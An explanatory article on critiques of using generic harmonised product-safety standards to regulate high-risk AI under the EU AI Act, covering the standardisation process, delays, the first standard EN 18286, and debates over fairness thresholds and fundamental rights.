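# Critiques of generic product-safety standards under the EU AI Act

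## How the AI Act uses product-safety standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July. The Act bans some practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing borrowers, as well as AI in surgical robots. For these systems, legislators wrote broad requirements and left the technical detail to standards, the documents in which specialists agree on how to make and test things. They took this method, called the New Legislative Framework (NLF), from the law on toys, lifts and medical devices.

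Since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, legal scholars and policy researchers have questioned whether product-safety standards are a suitable way to regulate AI. They ask how precise a standard can be when it has to serve every field, whether a technical document can settle questions of fundamental rights, and who should write such rules. Their objections depend on details of how the law works.

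### The New Legislative Framework

Under the EU's approach to product regulation, legislators decide what a product must achieve, and specialists work out how to achieve it. The specialists can revise their answer when the technology changes, without a new law. The EU has regulated products in roughly this way since the 1980s, and a 2008 decision gave the method its present form. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), an early legal analysis of the Commission's proposal, traced much of the proposal's wording to that decision.

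The law first sets out the essential requirements, which are the broad results a product must deliver. For example, a toy should not endanger the child who plays with it. The Commission then sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three European standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation). Both are private organisations, independent of the EU institutions, and their members are the national standards bodies. The request specifies which parts of the law the standards should cover and the deadline for them. The organisations may refuse it, but according to *Standard Setting*, a guide to the process (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), they usually accept even when they doubt they can meet the deadline.

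Working groups of experts from the national bodies write the draft, unanimously if possible and otherwise by consensus. The national bodies then comment on the complete text at a stage called enquiry. Their comments often conflict, so the drafters have to find a compromise or reject some comments and risk a disappointed country voting against the standard later. They can also drop the disputed material, but then the finished standard may not cover everything the Commission requested. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and if the standard passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it, usually for sale.

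At this point the document has no special legal force under the Act. The Commission assesses it against the request and the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, a product that follows the harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities and courts take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a question-and-answer page on the AI Act standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since public authorities now have to disprove conformity. An annex to each cited standard matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the law, showing how far the presumption reaches.

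Harmonised standards are voluntary. A manufacturer may interpret the essential requirements itself and meet them another way, but it must then show that it complies without the presumption of conformity. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that following the standard is both cheaper and safer.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. Manufacturers can assess some products themselves, but others need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such checks. Most notified bodies are private certification firms. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention the German and Austrian TÜV groups, which work in many sectors, and the Dutch Liftinstituut, which certifies elevators. Under toy law, a manufacturer may do the assessment alone if it has followed harmonised standards covering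 all the relevant requirements; otherwise it must generally go to a notified body. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it conforms, and can sell it across the EU. National market surveillance authorities deal with products that turn out not to comply.

Toys also show how narrow the standards can be. EN 71-14 covers trampolines, EN 71-4 covers chemistry sets, and EN 71-13 covers "olfactory board games", gustative games and cosmetic kits. These are vertical standards, each for one sector, product or use. A trampoline maker can therefore use a standard that already addresses the hazards of children bouncing. A horizontal, or generic, standard applies to every sector and use.

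### One list of requirements for high-risk AI

A system can become high-risk under the AI Act by two routes, one of which is based on Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws that includes those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law provides for third-party conformity assessment. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the legislation, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

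Annex III lists uses instead of products: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Most AI systems with these uses are plain software, and many had never come under product-safety law before. The provider (the organisation that develops a system and markets or uses it under its own name) can treat some Annex III systems as outside the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk. It must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

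Both routes lead to the same requirements, in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, whether the system is used for hiring or for surgery. (For a separate group of products in Annex I, such as aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery, the requirements are introduced through the sector's own law.) The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, build in logging, inform the organisations that will use the system, provide for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system for the provider's organisation.

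How the list applies to a given system depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definition as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider sets this purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider sells a program for ranking nurses' job applications, the program has to be accurate at that task, and the provider has to consider the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse.

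The requirements rely on open-ended phrases that contain no numbers or tests. Under Article 9, the risks that remain after the provider has taken precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and Article 15 calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy". Article 8 directs providers to take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting these requirements.

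Standards are supposed to fill the gap, and Pouget and colleagues use Article 9 to illustrate what a standard might contain. The standard could specify to whom a risk must be acceptable and who should judge this, perhaps a team that knows both the field of use and the technology. It could also describe how to estimate the remaining risk in a given situation, when to consult the people affected, and which hazards any competent developer should already know about.

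In its request to CEN and CENELEC the Commission named ten topics:

- risk management systems
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management systems for providers, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

The topics follow the articles of the Act rather than sectors or uses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard to appear, EN 18286 on quality management, as not specific to any sector and as part of a broader suite. CEN and CENELEC's joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards and prefers to build on international ones where these fit the Act. They do not always fit. An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission requested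 a new one because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's.

The Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the Commission relies on a code of practice. Following the code helps a company comply but does not give it the presumption of conformity.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards are late or inadequate. These are technical rules of its own that also carry a presumption of conformity. They bind providers somewhat more tightly than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When Pouget and colleagues last updated their guide, in July 2025, the Commission had given no public sign that it meant to use this power.

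### Self-assessment and notified bodies

For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, technical documentation and post-market monitoring plan against either the essential requirements or the standards, then declares conformity and applies the CE mark. No outside body has to examine a lawful tool for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or predicting crime before it goes into use, unless the tool also falls under one of the product laws in Annex I.

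Biometrics is the exception within Annex III. The category covers remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Providers of these systems need a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the requirements, in which case they may choose to assess the system themselves. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that, under a similar rule in the 2021 draft, notified bodies created specially for the AI Act might never have any work if the standards arrived on time.

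For AI in Annex I products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. A medical device that already needs a notified body still needs one. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid using a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. A manufacturer with high-risk AI in its product can do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for that AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirmed that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. It also allowed notified bodies from the older product regimes to assess AI under certain conditions, and gave them until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under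 the AI Act.

Harmonised standards supply the detail of the Act's requirements. For biometric systems and some products, their existence also determines whether anyone other than the maker must check the system before sale.

### The timetable

In 2021 the Commission expected the first AI standards to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025, around when the Act would start to apply. JTC 21 began work in June 2021, but the Commission did not adopt the formal request for standards until 22 May 2023. The standards were due by 30 April 2025.

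The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. In August 2024 the chair of JTC 21 told the press that the standards would be ready at the end of 2025. By April 2025 CEN and CENELEC were saying that some of the work would run into 2026, and they missed the 30 April deadline. According to press reports in May on an internal timeline, JTC 21 expected to finish most of the standards only after August 2026, and these would cover only part of the legal requirements. In June the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the Act's implementation, records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

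Providers would have faced duties with no cited standards to follow, and Pouget and colleagues reckoned that providers ideally needed the standards about a year in advance. The Commission proposed to change the law on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

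EU legislators cited late standards, the late appointment of national authorities, and the lack of common specifications and other guidance as reasons for the delay. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, a year later than planned. The duties will apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay therefore lets more existing systems stay in use without meeting the requirements.

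Standards organisations have been late with standards for medical devices and radio equipment as well as AI, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up European standardisation as a whole (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 by the end of July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This was the first citation under the AI Act, and it was still the only one when the European Parliament updated its briefing on 21 October. JTC 21 was still working on the other standards.

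## Can one set of standards be precise enough for every high-risk use?

JTC 21 still has to finish the standards on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, where the Act offers providers little more than words like "appropriate" and "effectively". Critics doubt that anyone can make these standards precise and also make them fit hiring, surgery and policing. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. A harmonised standard gives legal certainty only if its requirements are objectively verifiable, meaning that an assessor can check them without guessing what the drafters wanted.
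2. To write such a requirement, drafters need to know which technology they are dealing with, what people will use it for and what harm it could do.
3. The Act's high-risk systems have none of these in common.
4. Drafters of generic standards will therefore describe procedures, and leave open how accurate or how closely supervised a system has to be.

The argument owes most to Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Pouget's *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards* (2023) argues that nobody knew how to make neural networks, the systems behind most recent advances in AI, reliably respect safety and fundamental rights, or even how to test whether they did. Other organisations could avoid this problem by publishing high-level frameworks, but CEN and CENELEC could not, because consultants hired by the EU from the firm Ernst & Young would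 check that each standard was "objectively verifiable" before it became a harmonised standard.

Pouget foresaw three outcomes. CEN and CENELEC might write lax standards around imperfect tests, and dangerous systems would reach the market. The standards might be vague or late, leaving authorities to decide case by case, slowly and inconsistently. Or the EU might set the bar so high that developers could not use neural networks for many high-risk purposes. Pouget was willing to accept the third outcome, arguing that a system that cannot meet minimum expectations should not be in use.

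The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an essay Pouget wrote three months later, adds the problem of breadth under the name "verticality". Drafters probably need to write standards for a particular technology, a particular application, or both. The essay contrasts this with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which is meant for any technology and any use. The framework names the characteristics of trustworthy AI but doesn't point to any specific evaluation.

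*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (2024), by Pouget and the medical software consultant Ranj Zuhdi, discusses the two problems together and compares AI standards with those that engineers in older industries already use.

### What precise standards look like

The US federal standard for children's booster seats is more than 18,000 words long. It even specifies the temperature for washing the crash dummy's clothes, 71 to 82 °C. Pouget uses booster-seat safety in the Ada Lovelace essay as an example of a problem that engineers understand well.

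Pouget and Zuhdi's European example is the common specifications that the Commission adopted for tests diagnosing infections such as HIV and SARS-CoV-2. The specifications set how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which measurements to record and what scores the test must reach. A manufacturer can tell from its own results whether its test passes. The Commission could be this exact because these tests all do the same job and everyone agrees on what counts as a wrong result.

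Where a standard cannot set the numbers in advance, manufacturers rely on risk assessment. As Pouget and Zuhdi describe it, the manufacturer first lists the hazards that could arise from using or misusing the product, then rates each for severity and likelihood. On a simple scale, a "negligible" harm is temporary discomfort at most, a "moderate" one is a minor injury that needs treatment, and a "significant" one is serious injury, permanent impairment or death. Likelihood ranges from "unlikely" to "possible" (a few times in the product's life) to "very likely".

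A grid, usually three by three or five by five, combines the two ratings into a level of risk. If a pump could jam a few times during its life, and a jam could send the patient to a doctor, the manufacturer finds the square where "possible" meets "moderate" and checks its policy on acceptable risk to see whether it must change the design. If risk remains after that, the manufacturer must show that its precautions match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the risk. It must also monitor the product after sale and revise the ratings if they prove wrong.

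This scale measures bodily harm, so on a literal reading, a hiring program that consistently marks down older applicants has "negligible" severity because it injures nobody. Pouget and Zuhdi found that the existing general standards do not solve this problem. ISO 31000 (on risk management in general), ISO/IEC 23894 (on AI risk) and the NIST framework all require an organisation to document the consequences of a risk and decide what it will accept, but none gives meaningful guidance on how to make that decision when the harm is to fundamental rights.

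Older industries also have standards that turn risk ratings into concrete duties. IEC 61508 is an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, including their software. Engineers assign each safety function one of four "safety integrity levels", based on how dangerous a failure would be. The level determines the performance the function must achieve and the measures engineers must take, which are listed in a table. ISO 26262 has a similar scheme for cars, and IEC 62304 has one for medical software.

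Pouget and Zuhdi found no equivalent for AI. The closest was IEEE 7001, an engineering association's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It has five tiers of transparency that an assessor can check objectively, but the tiers are not linked to a risk assessment. A developer can therefore establish that its product is at tier three, for example, without knowing whether that is enough.

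They also cite a review of eight promising AI standards by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body. The reviewers rated the maturity and level of detail of all eight as middling or poor, and expected compliance with almost all of them to be hard to assess. Some standards organisations went further, suggesting that the EU should not use its product-safety method at all if it wanted both "subjective testing" and a high degree of legal certainty.

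This was the position in March 2024, when JTC 21 had not finished any standards. It shows that the drafters had little to build on, but doesn't settle what they could write with more time. The Joint Research Centre has since published a brief on the characteristics it expects the Act's harmonised standards to have.

### Machine learning and general-purpose models

Engineers check conventional software much as they check an engine. They divide it into simple components, test each one, and then confirm that the components work safely together. IEC 61508 depends on this procedure. Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine-learning systems to the human body. Developers do not design the systems' internal workings by hand, so an assessor has no specification to check each part against. The 2010 software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems for this reason.

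Assessors therefore have to test the behaviour of the whole system, and it is hard to know what to test for. Pouget gives the example of image-recognition systems that had learned to recognise the background of a picture instead of the object in it. Others relied on pixel patterns that no human could see, which researchers discovered only when someone thought to look. Even long testing does not guarantee safety. Pouget and Zuhdi note that the driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise had each logged over a million miles of evaluation, and their cars still had unacceptable accidents.

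Legislators tend to respond by requiring human oversight and explanations, so that people can catch what the tests miss. Pouget was sceptical of this too. A 2020 study had shown that developers could make an untrustworthy model look reliable by manipulating LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools for explaining individual decisions.

These examples come from 2024 and earlier, and the systems have changed a great deal since. They also support a different conclusion from the argument about breadth, because a committee writing a standard for hiring software alone would still have to decide how to test a neural network. A narrower standard addresses the variety of uses and harms, but it does not make the technology easier to inspect.

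AI systems are easier to assess when their use is narrow, though. Pouget allowed that imperfect tools combined with application-specific standards might be enough for narrow, low-risk uses. The history of medical devices suggests that they can sometimes be enough for riskier ones. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based devices received the CE mark in Europe, more than half of them for radiology, although no standard covered AI in such devices. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, regulators felt able to judge them because most performed a narrow task and their developers had trained them on well-defined, closed datasets. The CE marks show that assessors can reach decisions about machine learning when they know exactly what it is for, but they do not prove that the devices were safe.

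General-purpose models remove much of this advantage. Conventional risk management begins with a product's intended purpose, but a model such as GPT-4, built to predict the next word in a text, has either no particular purpose or a very broad one. Its developer can look for generic risks, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, but cannot test the model for every task it may later be used for. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that the same system would have to meet different requirements for giving medical advice than for conducting a job interview.

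Under the AI Act, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose AI model is the provider of a high-risk system. It has a specific purpose to test against, but it often lacks access to the model's internals. Safety standards generally assume that a developer controls the data, design and testing from beginning to end, whereas this company may know little about the training data and have only limited means of correcting a bias it finds.

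Pouget and Zuhdi suggest borrowing from IEC 62304. When medical software includes a component from elsewhere, the manufacturer has to assess the supplier's documentation and, if it is inadequate, carry out its own risk analysis and testing and add controls. Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This agreement may get the provider the documents it needs, but someone still has to decide which test results are good enough.

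### One clause in two workplaces

IEEE 7001 requires that a user be able to call up "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity". Suppose JTC 21 put a similar clause into a generic standard on human oversight.

The clause could work well in a recruitment office. A recruiter sees that the program has ranked an applicant 40th, asks why, and learns that a two-year gap in employment counted heavily. The recruiter has time to open the CV, notice that the gap was parental leave, and move the applicant up. To make the clause precise, a drafter could require the program to show the factors that most affected the ranking and the employer to let recruiters overrule it.

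A program in an emergency department might warn that a patient is about to deteriorate. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that emergency staff cannot always pause to understand an explanation, so safety has to depend more on other controls. A provider could therefore comply fully with the explanation clause without making the patient any safer. The hospital might also need evidence of how often the warning is wrong, a clear signal when the program is working outside the conditions in which the developer tested it, and a way for staff to carry on without it.

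A drafter who wants one text for both workplaces could require the explanation everywhere, but it would be of little use in the emergency department. Writing "where appropriate" instead would only repeat the Act. The most promising option is to follow IEC 61508 and tie stricter forms of oversight to higher levels of risk, which shows that a generic standard does not have to be vague. But the drafter would need a single scale for comparing an unfair rejection with a preventable death, and none exists.

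If the standards say "where appropriate", someone else has to decide what that means. Pouget and Zuhdi want the EU to pay for more AI expertise in notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to make up for imprecise standards. That would help with medical devices, many of which notified bodies already examine. But most providers of hiring software will assess their own compliance, so the first person to interpret the phrase will usually work for the provider.

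### The first harmonised standard

EN 18286 is an early indication of how JTC 21 is handling the problem. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October.

The standard gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, according to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm CMS examined the October 2025 draft in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* and found that it turned Article 17 of the Act into controls on governance, documentation, evidence and the system's life cycle, which a company can put in place and an auditor can check. For example, an auditor might confirm that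 a company has a procedure for testing its software and keeps the results. How accurate a program for ranking CVs has to be falls under a different topic in the Commission's request.

This fits the critics' prediction that generic standards would describe procedures, but it is weak evidence because Article 17 requires a quality management system, and any standard for one would describe procedures. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith also notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the whole Act, so a company that keeps good records but ignores the product cannot meet the standard. The standards on accuracy, robustness and human oversight will be a much better test. The critics will have been right if those standards also only require the provider to choose a suitable measure and record its reasons.

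### Sector standards as a remedy

In *Too broad to handle*, Gornet (2024) proposes refocusing the standards on vertical sectors. Gornet traces their breadth to the ethics charters that preceded the Act, whose broad principles passed into the law and then into the standards. Because the Act imposes the same obligations in every sector, drafters have to keep the standards general; they cannot define technical requirements without a context. They could set stricter requirements for a specific sector.

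Pouget and Zuhdi would keep the generic standards and adapt them. Drafters would state exactly which technologies, learning methods and uses each standard covers, since an accuracy test for a translation program may be irrelevant to image recognition in a car. Experts in each field would then identify which of the Act's requirements their existing standards meet, and choose suitable measures from the generic standards.

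The history of IEC 61508 favours this milder version. The car and medical-device industries built on this generic standard when they wanted something more specific. But they already had standards committees and long experience of testing, and they were all trying to prevent physical injury. Medical AI can follow the same path fairly easily, while many of the uses in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, have no comparable sector standards to adapt.

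Standards bodies could write standards for specific uses, but it would take time. Pouget and Zuhdi say a standard usually takes about three years to develop, and updates often take more than five. A committee that began work on a recruitment standard in December 2026 would finish around the end of 2029, two years after the duties for Annex III systems begin. During those two years, generic standards are probably the most that providers of hiring software can expect.

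A sector can also be too large a category. A hospital may use one program to read scans and another to shortlist nurses, and the second has more in common with a bank's recruitment software than with the first. EU legislators have acknowledged that the competence needed to assess AI depends on the technology as well as the field. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, introduced a list of codes that notified bodies must use to specify which kinds of AI they are applying to assess. Some codes refer to product laws or types of biometric system. Others distinguish systems that process text from those that process images, and both from generative AI. The codes determine who may assess a system without changing the requirements, but a committee could use the same categories to divide up a standard on accuracy.

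The amendment also moved AI in machinery towards sectoral law. Under the original timetable, the Act's high-risk requirements would have applied to it directly from August 2027. Now the Commission has to add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and protect people to a consistent level. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators cited the overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can gain the presumption of conformity by following the generic ones.

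Toys, lifts and medical devices stay under the AI Act, with two concessions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where particular AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already protects people at least as well. It must also ask the standards organisations for joint standards, so that a manufacturer can comply with the AI Act and the law for its product together. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) studied the Act's technical standards and made policy recommendations based on the challenges they found for AI providers. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, teaches digital regulation and is chief executive of a company that tests AI, which has a commercial interest in how the rules develop.

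In the same amendment, the European Union defended the horizontal approach. Legislators reasoned that bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack are risks of AI as such, so the Act adds to product law without duplicating it. This is a good reason for common requirements, but it does not show that a common test can measure bias in both a lift and a credit score.

All of these sectoral changes concern Annex I products, which already had their own technical standards. The generic requirements have not changed for hiring, education, credit and policing, which have the fewest sector standards and where the harm is rarely physical.

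## Can a technical standard settle questions of fundamental rights?

A committee that wrote a standard only for recruitment software would know the technology, the users and the likely harms. It would still have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, which expertise in recruitment doesn't settle. Privacy raises similar problems, and Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, gives the example of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19. Few people dispute that these tools should work for patients of every background, but it is much harder to agree on how representative the data must be and how much intrusion into patients' privacy is acceptable to achieve this.

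Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call questions of fundamental rights "hard normative questions". Answering one means trading off competing interests or choosing one reading of a contested idea such as equality or dignity. These questions arise because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty such rights. Standards bodies have little experience with such questions. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment, but not rights.

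### The argument against thresholds

In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights. They reason that because following a harmonised standard signals compliance with the law, its drafters will try to say what is good enough. For product safety, drafters often do this by setting a threshold, such as a level of fire resistance or a maximum error rate for a safety component.

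Gornet and Maxwell argue that nobody can set such a threshold for rights, because courts must decide in context whether someone has violated a right. For example, an employer that rejects more women than men may or may not have discriminated. A court would consider what the job required and whether the employer could have used a fairer way to choose, which a standards committee cannot know in advance. A fairness threshold would also amount to declaring some level of discrimination acceptable. Companies could use it to claim that their systems were "fair enough" and stop improving them.

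They conclude that standards may define measures and processes but should not set acceptable levels or trade-offs. A standard could list the known ways of measuring fairness, describe how to manage risks, or set out what a company's ethics officer may decide. It should not specify which measure to use for a given purpose, how unequal the results may be, or how much accuracy to give up for a fairer outcome.

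In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that the Act's design, which combines product safety with the protection of fundamental rights, can fail if it ignores the structural differences between these two traditions. Product-safety law mostly judges a type of product before anyone buys it, whereas a court hearing a rights claim usually looks at what happened to a particular person. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks, including risks to rights, until what remains is "acceptable", which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

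The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because courts also accept some interference with most rights if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim. But in court a judge weighs the interference against the aim with both sides present, while under the Act the provider does this first and usually alone.

### Who bears the errors

Choosing a measure can matter as much as choosing a threshold. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 50% will reoffend, and in the second 20%. The figures below are invented.

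| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, people the tool flags | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| All people the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flags that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, people the tool flags | 150 (30%) | 60 (7.5%) |

The tool treats the two groups equally by two reasonable measures. It flags 70% of future offenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group go on to offend. But someone who will not offend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

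The share of harmless people the tool flags is the product of three numbers: the ratio of offenders to harmless people, the share of offenders the tool finds, and the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones. The last two are the same for both groups (0.7 and 3/7), but the ratio of offenders to harmless people is 1 in one group and 0.25 in the other, so the tool flags 30% of harmless people in the first group and 7.5% in the second. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, only a tool that made no wrong flags, or found no offenders, could be equal on all three measures.

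A standard could instead require the tool to flag the same share of harmless people in both groups. If that share were 30%, and the tool still found 70% of offenders, it would flag 240 harmless people in the second group alongside the 140 offenders, so only 37% of its flags there would be correct. Choosing a measure for the standard therefore affects who bears the errors, even if the choice looks technical.

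Gornet and Maxwell illustrate this with COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica journalists accused it of penalising African Americans, because it wrongly rated them high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups. Both could be right, because they were using different definitions of fairness. If JTC 21 wrote one of these definitions into a harmonised standard, it would be taking a side in the dispute.

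Facial recognition requires a similar choice. Gornet and Maxwell describe several "equity measures" that NIST has considered. One compares the groups for which a system works best and worst, but small changes in the test can alter the result completely. Another averages errors across all groups, which is more stable but can hide very poor performance for one group. Developers must also decide which errors to reduce. A false match can lead police to accuse the wrong person, while a false non-match can repeatedly lock someone out of a building.

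This is a good argument against a standard that requires one measure everywhere, but it is less persuasive against a standard for a single use. A legislator could decide that wrongful accusations matter most in policing and require the corresponding measure. That decision would still be political, but applying the measure would be straightforward.

### What a CE mark shows

Gornet and Maxwell also worry that people will misread the CE mark on high-risk systems. The mark does not show that any public authority has approved a product, though consumers often read it as a guarantee of quality. The Commission's guide to product law describes it as a key indicator of compliance, but not proof. Some breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the mark turned out to be seriously defective.

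Gornet and Maxwell expect people to make the same mistake about rights and assume that a CE-marked system respects them. Their evidence comes from ordinary products, so this is a prediction. A rejected job applicant may never see the mark on the hiring software. The employer who buys the software is more likely to see it and might conclude that someone has already dealt with the legal risk of discrimination.

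The presumption of conformity does not decide a claim under equality law. A court could find that an employer had discriminated even if its software met every applicable standard.

### Thresholds that trigger an investigation

Pouget and Zuhdi want the Commission to set thresholds for acceptable risks to fundamental rights. Drafters at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to set them because they feel they lack the expertise and authority to interpret the law. The Commission would define levels of severity for infringements of different rights, as existing scales do for injuries, and combine severity with the likelihood of infringement. It would work with civil society groups to decide which risks were acceptable. It could issue the result as guidelines or as common specifications, which the Act allows where harmonised standards do not deal adequately with rights.

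The thresholds would depend on the right at stake and how the AI system is used. In job evaluation, for example, a consistent 20% disparity in scores between groups defined by gender, race or age could require further investigation. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest the threshold might be much lower for access to medical services.

US discrimination law offers a precedent in the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in their 1978 hiring guidelines. If an employer's selection rate for one group was less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treated this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hired 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants would fall below that threshold, because 45 is 75% of 60. The employer could still defend its selection method by showing that it was related to the job. A smaller gap could also count against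 an employer if it was statistically and practically significant.

Regulators can therefore attach numbers to a right, so the claim that rights cannot have thresholds is too broad. But officials use the four-fifths rule to decide when to look more closely, and it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. Pouget and Zuhdi's 20% figure would work the same way. Gornet and Maxwell's objection is much stronger against a number that does settle the legal question.

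If a harmonised standard set a numerical limit on the gap in outcomes between groups of people, that limit could easily become a safe harbour. A provider that stayed within it would be presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagreed would have to prove otherwise. Drafters could reduce this danger by requiring providers to investigate and report any gap above a certain size, while stating that smaller gaps are not automatically acceptable.

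The four-fifths rule also depends on a choice of measure, since it compares selection rates and not error rates. If the invented tool above screened job applicants and a flag meant rejection, 50% of the first group and 80% of the second would be selected. The first group's rate would be 62.5% of the second's, so the tool would fail the test despite being equally reliable for both. Some people would say this failure shows an injustice, and others that the rule doesn't account for a real difference between the groups.

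A European numerical threshold would be a bigger departure from existing law than the American one was. Laux and colleagues point out that EU equality law and its case law rarely set specific thresholds that apply generally, and that courts decide case by case what equality requires. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) see one advantage for European drafters, who can work from the EU's own rights without needing a worldwide consensus. The drafters might still produce standards too vague to guide providers or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values involved.

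### Disclosure and impact assessment

Laux and colleagues warn that if a standard leaves these questions open, providers will answer them, and can set their own ethical thresholds and trade-offs while still counting as compliant. This is a serious problem for Gornet and Maxwell, who want regulators and judges to decide what is acceptable, because most systems will reach the market before any regulator or judge has looked at them.

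Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting without defining which results are good enough. The provider of a recruitment tool might have to report its results on several measures of fairness, describe its training data and explain the choices it made. Employers, applicants, civil society groups, regulators and courts could request this information to judge the system in the setting where it is used.

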